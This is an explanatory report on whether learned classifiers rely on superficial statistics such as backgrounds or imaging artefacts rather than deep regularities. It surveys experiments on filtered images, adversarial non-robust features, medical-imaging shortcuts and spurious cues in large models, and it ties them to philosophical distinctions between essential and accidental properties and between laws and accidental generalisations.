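# Superficial Statistics and Essential Features: Can Learned Models Tell Accidental from Deep Regularities?

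## What is the question, and where does it come from?

An image classifier is a program that assigns labels such as "cow" to photographs. It learns from photographs that people have already labelled, called the training data, rather than from handwritten rules for telling a cow from a camel. An algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match most of the labels. Engineers then measure how often the program is right on new photographs, called the test data. High accuracy shows that the program has found some pattern that connects pictures with labels, but not which pattern. The program may be identifying cows by the grass they are often photographed on.

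Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a few pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. It labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" and "pasture", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water" and "beach", and in one picture "mammal", but never "cow". A few pictures prove little, but the paper also reports a proper measurement, using pictures of animals from automatic cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A network trained on pictures from some camera sites misidentified 19.06% of the animal pictures from those sites and 41.04% of those from new sites.

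In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned the cow example into a thought experiment. Suppose that most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can then get nearly all its training pictures right by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it will fail on a cow standing on sand. Later papers sometimes describe this as a real experiment. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) says that Beery and colleagues trained a network on cows and camels, but the animals in their camera-trap pictures were bobcats, coyotes and other wildlife of the American Southwest.

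Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. Greenness and the presence of a cow-like outline are both features. If y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and each feature f is scaled to have mean zero and variance one, then the usefulness of f is the average of y·f(x) over all pictures x. Suppose there are equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels on grass. A feature that equals +1 for grass and −1 for anything else then has a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the outline identifies the animal in only 85% of the pictures of each kind, because some animals are half hidden, its usefulness is 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. Grass is then the better predictor, and where the two features disagree, relying on grass gives more right answers.

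The test data would not expose the fault. Engineers usually pool their photographs, shuffle them and set some aside for testing, so training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. In this i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") setting, the grass rule also scores about 90% on the test pictures. The rule fails under a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. The usefulness of grass drops to zero in a country where cows and camels stand on grass equally often, and turns negative where the cows are on the beach and the camels in the meadow. The outline's usefulness stays at 0.7 in both places, provided the animals are no harder to see.

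### The claim of 2019

The claim at issue arose in a debate about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these as malfunctions that better models would not have. Ilyas and colleagues argued that many of them come from non-robust features, which predict the label on natural photographs but which a very small change to the input can reverse. Such features are real patterns, and a classifier that relies on them also does well on new photographs. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for helping to predict the label, so "a tail" or "ears", as they put it, is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

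In August 2019 the online journal Distill published a discussion of this paper, with a comment by two machine-learning researchers, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks. Researchers on distribution shift already accepted that a model lacks robustness largely because it "latches onto superficial statistics in the data", and Gilmer and Hendrycks regarded the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of this principle. They argued that such statistics in images may help a model in the i.i.d. setting, even though people may neither use them nor find them intuitive, and that the model fails when something corrupts them after deployment. They supported this with tests on filtered and corrupted images, and recommended that researchers build harder and more varied test sets and stop concentrating on tiny perturbations.

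Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), and welcomed a wider notion of robustness as a way to find the features "we actually want our models to rely on". By that wording, the standard depends on what people want from a model rather than on what cows are like.

In their comment, Gilmer and Hendrycks make an engineering claim that one can test by altering the images and counting the errors. They do not define "superficial", and they never use the words "essential" or "accidental". Reading "superficial" as "accidental" adds the philosophical claim that some patterns belong to the nature of things while others merely happen to hold, and that models fail because they pick up the second kind. One can reject this addition and still accept the engineering claim.

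Others carried the subject into philosophy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connected the finding of Ilyas and colleagues to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting new cases to resemble past ones. Šekrst and Skansi (2022), in *Machine learning and essentialism*, explicitly applied the vocabulary of essence to machine learning. They concluded that when a model learns from labelled examples, the essences are in the labels, which people wrote, so a classifier's success is not evidence that nature contains essences. This seems right about the category "cow", but it does not settle whether the grass or the cow's outline is the deeper regularity, since both can be used to predict the same label.

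We can avoid prejudging the question by using two more modest terms. A superficial statistic is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when circumstances change in ways the user cares about. A deep regularity is a pattern that still holds across a wide range of changed circumstances and interventions, and its depth is a matter of degree. The practical problem has persisted since the models of 2019. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match pictures with text and found almost no relation between a model's size and its accuracy on the hardest cases, where the background and neighbouring objects were both misleading.

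### Two meanings of "accidental"

The word "accidental" has two uses in philosophy, and the philosophical reading of the 2019 claim tends to merge them. The older use describes a thing's properties. Aristotle connected a thing's essence with the question of what it is. "Human" is at least part of an answer to "What is Socrates?", but "fond of dogs" is not. Philosophers in the second half of the twentieth century mostly preferred a definition in terms of necessity. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Essential vs. Accidental Properties* calls existence-conditioned, a thing could not exist without its essential properties but could lack its accidental ones.

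The two approaches give different results. Kit Fine pointed out in 1994 that Socrates could not exist without being distinct from the Eiffel Tower, though this is hardly part of what Socrates is. Robertson Ishii (2024), in *Two Senses of ‘Essence’ and a Straw Man*, therefore separates "modal essence", how a thing must be, from "whatness essence", what it is. This report is concerned with the modal sense, in which a property is essential if a thing could not lack it while remaining that thing, or a thing of that kind.

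Classifiers sort things into kinds, and Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made the best-known modern claims about the essences of kinds. They held that nothing could be a cat without being an animal, or water without consisting of H2O. People had to discover both facts by investigation, but on Kripke's account observation provides only part of our knowledge of essences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we learn by observation that Socrates is human, but to conclude that he is essentially human we also need the principle that everything has its kind essentially, which we know, if at all, independently of observation. A learner with only photographs would lack that principle.

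W. V. Quine doubted that the distinction made sense, because he saw no sense in asking which of a thing's properties are essential apart from how it is described. Someone who is both a mathematician and a cyclist seems necessarily rational and only incidentally two-legged when described as a mathematician, but the reverse when described as a cyclist. Defenders of essences reply that the question seems intelligible whatever words pick the person out. Quine's doubt still has some force for classifiers, because a label is a description. The tagger that Beery and colleagues tried labelled one picture both "cow" and "pasture", and grass is the right feature to use for "pasture".

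The other use of "accidental" applies to generalisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two generalisations, that every sphere of gold is less than a mile across and that every sphere of uranium is too. As far as anyone knows, both are true everywhere and always. The first is an accident, since nobody happens to have gathered that much gold. The second is lawlike, because a far smaller mass of uranium would set off a chain reaction and destroy the sphere. The difference lies in what would have happened in other circumstances, which a list of all the spheres that ever exist would not show. Nelson Goodman suggested that lawlikeness also matters for learning, because observed cases confirm a generalisation only if it is lawlike. Philosophers still disagree about what makes a generalisation a law. David Lewis held that the laws are the generalisations that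 belong to every true description of the world that best balances simplicity and strength, while David Armstrong held that a law is a relation of necessitation between properties.

The cow example shows which of the two distinctions a classifier would need. Perhaps a cow must be an animal and descend from cattle. Neither property helps to tell cows from camels in photographs, since ancestry isn't visible and camels are animals too. The outline, horns and hide markings do help, but they are accidental, since a cow that has lost its horns or a leg is still a cow. Standing on grass is also accidental, so the first distinction puts useful clues like the outline in the same class as a bad clue like the grass.

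"Animals with this outline are cows" would still have been true if the herd had wandered down to the beach, but the accidental generalisation "animals on grass are cows" would not. The classifier therefore needs a lawlike generalisation from visible appearance to label.

A believer in essences could reply that the outline is a reliable sign only because the descent and genes that make cows what they are also produce their shape, but not the meadow around them. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a similar view when they connect a stable description of an object with the causal question "Why is it a cow?" This may well explain why the regularity is deep, but a classifier can use the outline without representing the explanation, much as farmers recognised cattle long before genetics.

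The regularity is also imperfect, since a fibreglass cow outside a dairy has the outline too. Philosophers of science find the same difficulty in scientific laws. Galileo's law of free fall holds only on Earth, and biology has few generalisations without exceptions. Mitchell, in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, proposes replacing the division into laws and accidents with several dimensions, among them stability and strength. Stability across the settings that matter to the user is probably the most we can ask of a cow classifier.

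### Three versions of the question

Whether a learner can tell deep regularities from superficial statistics depends on what it has besides its examples. Prior structure is anything outside the training sample that shapes learning, such as the design of a network or the choice of labels. It gives the learner an inductive bias, a tendency to choose some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well.

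A background ontology is a more demanding form of prior structure. It is an account of what kinds of things, properties and causes exist, which the learner has before it processes the data. Engineers sometimes write one by hand. *Integration of the DOLCE top-level ontology into the OntoSpec methodology* describes a method that requires the modeller to decide whether each property of a concept is essential or contingent. An ontology for the cow problem might specify that animals move and are separate from the ground under them. An ontology can be useful without being true, and Šekrst and Skansi rightly distinguish commitments about nature from those an AI system needs in order to work.

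In the first version of the question, the learner gets only a single shuffled set of labelled photographs. Can it work out from them that grass is an unreliable cue? Shuffling can discard useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a well-known collection of handwritten digits, which came from different writers under different conditions. The popular version mixes the writers evenly between training and test sets, which discards information about what stays the same from one writer to the next.

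The second version restores that information. The photographs come in separate batches, each labelled with its setting, or environment. If 80% of cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in another, the link between grass and cows varies while the link between outline and cows stays the same. The data might also record interventions, such as someone leading a cow onto sand to photograph it. This version is much closer to the test that separated uranium from gold, because each new setting is a small sample of what happens in other circumstances. But Arjovsky and colleagues want predictions that hold in every possible environment, including hypothetical ones in which someone has switched off the Sun, and they compare these environments to philosophers' possible worlds. Any actual record covers only a few environments, and only the differences that someone chose to write down.

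The third version concerns a learner that has general-purpose biases, such as a preference for simple rules, but no knowledge of animals, meadows or cameras. Its data may come in a single pile or in separate batches. If such a learner can reliably find the deep regularity, drawing the distinction requires some prior structure but no background ontology of the domain. If it cannot, the missing knowledge must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the labels or from the people who decided which settings to record.

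## Do networks rely on superficial statistics, and does more data cure it?

By 2017, image networks classified new photographs very accurately but failed when the photographs were changed in ways people could hardly see. To explain this, Jo and Bengio (2017) proposed in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* that training and test photographs share many superficial cues, so a network can do well on both without learning anything more abstract about the objects. To test this, they needed a second set of photographs in which the same objects were just as recognisable but the surface statistics differed.

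### Filtered photographs

They made such sets with Fourier analysis, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, low-frequency waves capture gradual changes of light and colour, while narrow, high-frequency waves capture edges and fine texture. Most of the energy in natural photographs lies in the low and middle frequencies, so one can delete many of the other waves and still recognise the objects. Let F(X) be the strengths of the waves in an image X, and let M be a mask with a 1 for each wave to keep and a 0 for each wave to delete. The filtered image is F⁻¹(M·F(X)), where F⁻¹ turns wave strengths back into pixels.

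Jo and Bengio worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as frogs and ships. One mask kept only the waves near the lowest frequency, a little over a third of the total. Another deleted about a tenth of the waves, chosen at random but the same for every image. They trained networks on one version of the photographs and tested them on every version. Their deepest network, with 200 layers, had these error rates:

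| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-frequency test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

A network trained on low-frequency images misclassified only 7.07% of new ones, so the filter had left enough information to identify the objects. The network trained on ordinary photographs had the same information, but it also depended on something the filter changed, and its errors more than quadrupled. Increasing the depth from 92 layers to 200 hardly helped, reducing the difference between the network's best and worst test results from 20.21 to 18.15 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, the pattern was similar but the difference was smaller, about 6.4 points.

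Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio did not regard this as a cure. They thought the network had probably acquired a superficial robustness to these particular filters, and that some other alteration would open a new gap. One could reply that people also learn to ignore changes of light by seeing things in many lights, and Jo and Bengio call the comparison with humans unfair for this reason. But somebody has to decide which variations to add, and Jo and Bengio chose theirs because they already believed that the deleted waves have nothing to do with being a frog. They supported that belief with sample pictures rather than a test of human viewers.

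In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered images much more severely. They removed all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, then trained and tested networks on what remained. The filtered pictures look plain grey to people unless the contrast is boosted, yet the networks named the right category for more than 50% of them, compared with 76% for a network trained and tested on ordinary photographs. When the researchers kept only the lowest frequencies, so that the pictures looked like globs of colour, accuracy still exceeded 30%. Gilmer, a co-author, draws on these results in his comment with Hendrycks.

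These results show that the grey residue contains a great deal of information about the category, but not that a network uses it when given the whole photograph. Yin and colleagues therefore took networks trained on ordinary photographs and added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. The networks were highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest, and some strong patterns reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 10% while people could still recognise the objects.

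However, a network can be sensitive to a pattern without relying on it. The network may give weight to a pattern that fitted its training photographs by chance and doesn't help with new ones, and disturbing that pattern would also cause errors. Engstrom and colleagues call this possibility "World 1", in which adversarial examples are bugs. In their "World 2", adversarial examples exploit features that help with new photographs. Distinguishing between the two required a different kind of experiment.

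### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues asked whether the patterns that adversarial changes exploit are enough on their own to classify ordinary photographs. They took an ordinary trained network and a CIFAR-10 photograph, say of a dog, and picked a new category t, say "cat". They then searched within a small distance ε of the original for the image x′ that minimises L(x′, t), which measures how far the network is from classifying the image as a cat. The result still looks like a dog to a person, but the network classifies it as a cat, and they stored it with the label "cat". They repeated this for the whole collection and trained a new network on the altered pictures with their apparently wrong labels. They then tested the new network on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

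With randomly chosen new categories, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and an ordinary network scored 95.3%. A second experiment used a fixed rule, under which, for example, every dog becomes a cat and every cat becomes a ship. The visible object then predicts the new label perfectly during training, so a network that relied on it would call every test dog a cat and get almost nothing right. The actual network got 43.7% right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9% for random categories and 64.4% for the fixed rule.

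The fixed rule also answers an objection that Gabriel Goh raised in the Distill discussion. With random categories, the alteration might push a visible feature slightly towards the new label, and a network could learn from that shift. Suppose a feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the alteration can shift it by at most 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is initially unrelated to them, and small shifts can create a relation. Under the fixed rule, a dog relabelled "cat" moves from −1 to −0.9 at most, so the feature still strongly indicates "dog". The 43.7% must therefore come mainly from patterns that small changes can reverse.

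Engstrom and colleagues describe a more everyday example of the effect. A mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse in a meadow "frog". A second network trained on such labels will learn to associate green with frogs, and will classify real frogs fairly well.

Ilyas and colleagues then built a dataset to test whether removing non-robust features would make ordinary training produce a robust classifier. They started from an adversarially trained network. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm looks for the small change δ that most increases the network's error L on each picture x, and the network learns from the changed picture. Training thus minimises the average of max L(x+δ, y) instead of the average of L(x, y), where y is the correct label. A feature that a small change can reverse is therefore of little use to the network.

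The researchers treated g(x), the numbers in the network's last layer before its answer, as a list of the features it had learned to use. For each training photograph x, they took another photograph, chosen without regard to x's label, and adjusted its pixels until its features nearly matched g(x). They gave the result x's label. Anything left over from the starting photograph was unrelated to that label, so it could not help a network learn. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these "robustified" pictures was accurate on unaltered test photographs and also resisted adversarial changes fairly well.

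As a control, the researchers built another dataset the same way, but took the features from an ordinary network. A network trained on it had good accuracy on ordinary photographs but almost no resistance to adversarial changes. Since the training method was the same in both cases, it cannot be the whole cause of the weakness, and the features available in the data must matter too. The researchers describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, or advance preference, on which features a network may use. People set this preference when they decide how large a change to allow and how to measure it.

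Not every adversarial example arises in this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some from which a new network could learn nothing useful, and Engstrom and colleagues accept that such bugs exist alongside the useful features. The cause is still disputed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples mainly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Whatever the cause, the result with the fixed rule is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks rely mainly on the features people use.

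### Bugs, features and fog

Gilmer and Hendrycks argued that adversarial training does not remedy reliance on superficial statistics in general, even if it discourages the use of fragile features. In their view, adversarially trained networks are "biased towards different kinds of superficial statistics". These networks are more robust to fine-grained noise but less robust to low-frequency changes such as fog. They reported that adversarial training cut accuracy under fog from 85.7% to 55.3%.

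Those figures seem to come from a different test. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports them for the most severe of five levels of contrast reduction in CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test photographs with artificial noise, blur, weather and other damage. Yin and colleagues also report them for contrast. For the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%, so the argument still holds.

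The worst case exaggerates the loss of accuracy. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced accuracy from 90.0% to 72.6% when averaged over the five levels of fog, and from 96.3% to 87.3% on undamaged photographs. About half of the average loss in fog is therefore a general loss of accuracy. The same training helped a great deal under some other kinds of damage, raising accuracy from 56.8% to 80.2% for pictures blurred as if by frosted glass.

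Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the ImageNet result as another case of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people, and did not defend adversarial training against this criticism. But they added that most researchers had regarded brittleness under noise, too, as a mere defect. If the brittle features help with new photographs, keeping them should improve a model. A pattern can be both useful and superficial, because it can predict labels well on photographs from the same source but fail on foggy ones. Whether a predictive pattern is any less real because people cannot interpret it is a separate question.

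Yin and colleagues also tried to make a network tolerate fog by training it on pictures with added noise whose frequencies matched those of fog, but accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A varied mixture of image transformations, which other researchers had selected only for its effect on ordinary accuracy, worked much better, raising average accuracy across all the kinds of damage from 77.3% to 86.1% and accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 94.6%. Variety helped more than closely imitating the statistics of fog, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes that broad data will solve the problem.

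### The beer drinkers' knees

Medicine has some of the clearest cases of shortcut learning, in which a model gets its answers from a cue unrelated to the intended task. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained ResNet18, a small standard image network, on two tasks it should not have been able to do. The network had to predict from knee X-rays alone whether a patient avoided beer and, separately, whether a patient avoided refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research collection.

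Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The AUC is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the trait than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1, so the network was far from perfect but clearly better than chance.

The algorithm probably relied on the circumstances in which each X-ray was taken. Medical Independent mentions differences in equipment, and Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Using the same collection and type of network, researchers could also identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy, and the centres differed in the patients they saw.

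Suppose two centres contribute equal numbers of patients, and 70% of the patients at one and 40% at the other drink beer. A network that identifies the centre perfectly, but uses no other information about the patient, would then predict beer drinking with an AUC of about 0.65.

Dartmouth Health, whose researchers led the study, says the predictions have no medical basis. That may be slightly too strong, since an X-ray can also contain clues to a patient's age, sex or weight, which may be related to drinking. The score does not measure how much each cue contributed. An ordinary test on held-out X-rays would not expose the problem either, because these come from the same centres and machines. The researchers noticed it only because the question was absurd. If they had asked about arthritis, the same cues might have improved the score, and the result would have seemed medically valid.

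### Why broader data breaks some correlations and spares others

More data can mean more examples from the same sources or examples from more varied ones. In the cow example, the usefulness of grass was 0.8 and that of the outline was 0.7. A million more photographs from the same country would only make these estimates more precise. Adding an equal number of photographs from a country where grass is no guide to the animal would lower the usefulness of grass in the combined collection to 0.4 and leave that of the outline at 0.7. The outline would then be the better predictor, even though nobody had told the network which feature to prefer.

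When each source has the same balance of cows and camels and the same overall share of grass, the usefulness of grass as a feature in the combined data is the weighted average w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, where each u is its usefulness in one source and each w is that source's share of the data. Broad data therefore weakens a correlation that varies from source to source, but not one that is equally strong in all of them. For example, open umbrellas mostly appear with rain in holiday snapshots, news pictures and film stills, so adding more of all three will not teach a network that an umbrella is an unreliable sign of the weather.

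A network may still rely on a correlation that varies between sources if each picture reveals its source. Suppose that fences look different in the two countries. A network can then learn to use grass where it sees the first kind of fence and the outline where it sees the second. If the two cues err independently, this is the most accurate rule available. It is right 90% of the time in the first country and 85% in the second, or 87.5% overall, compared with 85% for using the outline everywhere. Ordinary training favors this conditional rule, even though it still fails when a cow in the first country is on a beach. A larger network may be better at learning such rules.

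The knee X-rays fit this pattern. They came from several clinical centres, but pooling them did not stop a network from using differences between centres, because it could recognise which centre an image came from. A model may also use a spurious feature when a reliable one is available. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that simple classifiers did so even on tasks easy enough that one would expect them to ignore the spurious feature. The researchers traced this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that spurious correlations produce in the training data.

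*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that good average results in a new setting can hide the problem. Olawale Salaudeen, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues at MIT trained thousands of models on data from one setting and tested them in another. Salaudeen's algorithm searched the new data for groups of examples on which the models did not keep their ranking from the first setting, though researchers had generally assumed they would. According to Ghassemi, the model with the best average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. For instance, chest X-ray models that improved overall diagnosis did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs.

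The team excluded the examples that models most often got wrong, so that merely difficult cases would not count as evidence of shortcuts. But the algorithm picks its groups after seeing which models fail on them. The percentages therefore measure how much a good average can hide, and a hospital could not use them to estimate how often its own patients would be affected.

### Tests on large models

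Language models learn from far more varied material than any hospital network, and many are then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrower set. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the broad training protects a model from a shortcut in the narrow set. They used OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had already trained on 3 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Their fine-tuning set contained 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern, so grammar alone revealed the kind of answer required.

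The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the original wording and 93% when synonyms replaced the key words. It also gave the original answer 93% of the time when antonyms replaced them, although that answer no longer fit the sentence. When the researchers moved the same names into the grammatical pattern of another kind of fact, accuracy fell to 40%. Size did not help, since the drop was 51 percentage points for the smallest model, 41 for the middle one and 54 for the largest.

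Shaib and colleagues also describe a model that answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" But when random words filled the familiar grammatical pattern, the models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time, so the pattern alone was usually not enough to produce it.

Size did help with a different weakness, inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. When the researchers expressed a fact in new grammar but kept its meaning and subject area, accuracy rose from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest. A model can largely overcome this inconsistency while still relying on a shortcut.

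The researchers planted a perfect correlation in this experiment. The result shows that broad earlier training does not prevent a model from learning a new shortcut, but it does not show how often real data contain one. They looked for natural cases in a public fine-tuning set. On its sentiment-classification questions, OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% with synonyms in familiar patterns and 48% in unfamiliar ones, while OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. These gaps are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, and this sorting alone would produce part of the difference. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the set, and they did not test models that reason at length before answering.

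A wrong answer about a picture can also come from failing to see the object properly, rather than from relying on a shortcut. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, tries every question without its picture and rewrites or removes those that a model could answer from the wording or from common knowledge. This prevents a model from scoring well without looking, but it does not distinguish a model that misperceives a picture from one that sees it clearly and follows a misleading cue in it. Distinguishing them requires removing the cue and checking whether the error disappears.

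Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*. They started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, used GPT-4o to identify errors that might come from a misleading cue, and had people check its suggestions. That left 194 questions. For each one, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, such as a sunny street with and without an open umbrella. The correct answer was the same for all twenty pictures. The researchers kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three leading models by 30 percentage points or more.

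None of the 15 models tested scored above 37.9% on the original pictures, where guessing would give 40.7%. These scores exaggerate the problem because the researchers had selected the pictures from GPT-4o's mistakes. The generated pictures are a fairer test. On those with the cue, the best model scored 51.5%, whereas the models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Some of the 124 cases look more like failures of perception, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person. But about a third involve objects that usually appear together, as when a model classifies someone walking with ski poles as skiing.

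Size gave no consistent advantage here either. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78.2% against 73.1%) but lower on generated pictures with misleading cues (38.1% against 42.6%). This agrees with the comparison of 194 models by Sarridis and colleagues. o4-mini and o3, OpenAI models that reason before answering, scored highest on the misleading pictures. All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then, so these scores don't describe current models.

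Instructions helped somewhat. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the misleading pictures from 42.9% to 48.4%, and telling it to watch for misleading features raised it to 58.1%. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated pictures with some of the cues and tested it on original pictures with other cues. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

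They suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring a dominant cue and attending to the whole scene, and that it lost accuracy elsewhere because shortcuts normally help. But the model may instead have learned to reject the obvious answer, because the answer that the cue suggests is always wrong in the fine-tuning pictures. That rule would itself be a superficial statistic, since it holds for these pictures but not for most others. Mixing ordinary pictures into the fine-tuning set gave intermediate results, 64.8% on the misleading pictures and 74.5% on ordinary ones, which fits either explanation. Testing the model on pictures of people with umbrellas in the rain would help to decide between them, since a model that attends to the whole scene should still say that it is raining.

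## By what standard is a feature superficial?

Researchers do not agree on what a shortcut is. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three definitions in current use. A shortcut may be a feature that predicts well on i.i.d. data but fails under a distribution shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, or a feature that a small adversarial change can reverse. These definitions are not equivalent. For example, a model that recognizes cows by the grass behind them will fail when the cows are on a beach, but slightly changing each pixel will not turn a meadow into sand. Grass is therefore a shortcut by the first definition but not by the third.

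Most researchers call a correlation spurious without defining the term. They briefly give a reason, such as that the cue is irrelevant to the task, that it will not generalise, that a person would not use it, or that using it does harm. Statisticians have an older standard, by which a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or from confounding, where a third factor causes both variables.

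### Five verdicts on grass

By the statistical standard, whether the grass is a superficial feature depends on how it came to be behind the cows. If a photographer happened to visit the dairy farms in a green week and the camels in a dry one, the correlation is a coincidence. If a wet climate produces both rich pasture and dairy farming, the climate is a confounder. But farmers also put cows on grass because cows eat it, so the kind of animal is a cause of the background and the correlation is not, strictly speaking, spurious. The classifier then has to infer the cause from its effect, but it does the same when it uses the outline, since being a cow causes the shape.

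A non-causal cue can also be worth using. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) calls non-causal correlations "spurious" and proves that relying on them can improve predictions for new data from the training distribution.

Relevance depends on the task, and in practice the list of labels defines the task. ImageNet's labels include "tench", a freshwater fish, and one picture in that category shows an angler posing with a catch. The labels also include "scuba diver", but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant, although the photographer was probably at least as interested in the person holding it.

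Li and colleagues propose a definition that makes this dependence easy to calculate. It uses pairs of pictures with the same outline and different backgrounds. Each pair scores 1 if the classifier gives both pictures the same answer and 0 if it does not, minus 1 if their true labels are the same. The average over all such pairs is S(background). Pairs with the same background and different outlines give S(outline) in the same way. The background is a shortcut relative to the outline if S(background) is smaller than S(outline), and half the difference measures the bias.

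Suppose a classifier uses only the background. It gives different answers for a cow on grass and a cow on sand, whose true labels are the same, so S(background) is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer for a cow and a camel on grass, whose true labels differ, so S(outline) is 1 − 0 = 1. The bias is 1, the maximum. Now replace the labels "cow" and "camel" with "pasture" and "desert". The background classifier now has a bias of 0, and a classifier that uses only the outline has a bias of 1. The definition takes the true labels as given, so it does not help decide which labels to use.

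Anyone who judges a feature superficial by whether it generalises has to specify where the classifier must work, and researchers seldom do. The answer can't be "everywhere", because for any correlation we can describe a population in which it fails, so every feature would be spurious. Grass is a good cue for inspectors who only visit farms in a country where 90% of cows stand on grass. Testing the classifier on pictures from another city in that country might not expose the cue's weakness, but pictures from another continent probably would.

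People recognise cows by context, such as grass, as well as by shape, especially when a picture is ambiguous or degraded, as Zhou and Firestone (2019) note in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. Someone who sees a distant brown blur in a meadow will guess "cow" partly because of the meadow. Visual perception also varies between cultures to some extent, so there is no single set of "features a person would use". Human-likeness is also not always desirable. Hospitals, for example, would like diagnostic systems to find what radiologists miss.

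How much harm a superficial feature does depends on what happens when the model makes an error. A wrong tag in a holiday album hurts nobody, but a car that fails to recognise a cow on asphalt could kill its passengers. Relying on a correlation can do harm even when the correlation is stable. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so mentions of these groups predict abuse, and a filter that learns this will block innocent posts that name them. Similarly, most nurses are women, but one can still object to an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman.

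The standards give different answers most clearly for an app used only where cows always graze on grass and camels always live in the desert. Grass is a reliable and harmless cue there, and it is causally linked to the cows. But it is irrelevant to which animal is in the picture, and a person with a clear view would not need it.

### Noise, signal and artefacts

Human-likeness matters most in the dispute over non-robust features, because people generally cannot perceive them. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that this dispute has overlooked the possibility that the patterns behind adversarial examples are artefacts, which carry information about the objects although the instrument or the processing helps to create them. Researchers first assumed that the patterns were noise that networks had memorised. After Ilyas and colleagues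 showed that many of them help to classify new photographs, it became natural to regard them as signal, meaning real features of the objects.

A lens flare is an artefact that indicates the position and strength of a light source, but its shape and colour depend as much on the diameter and coating of the lens as on the light.

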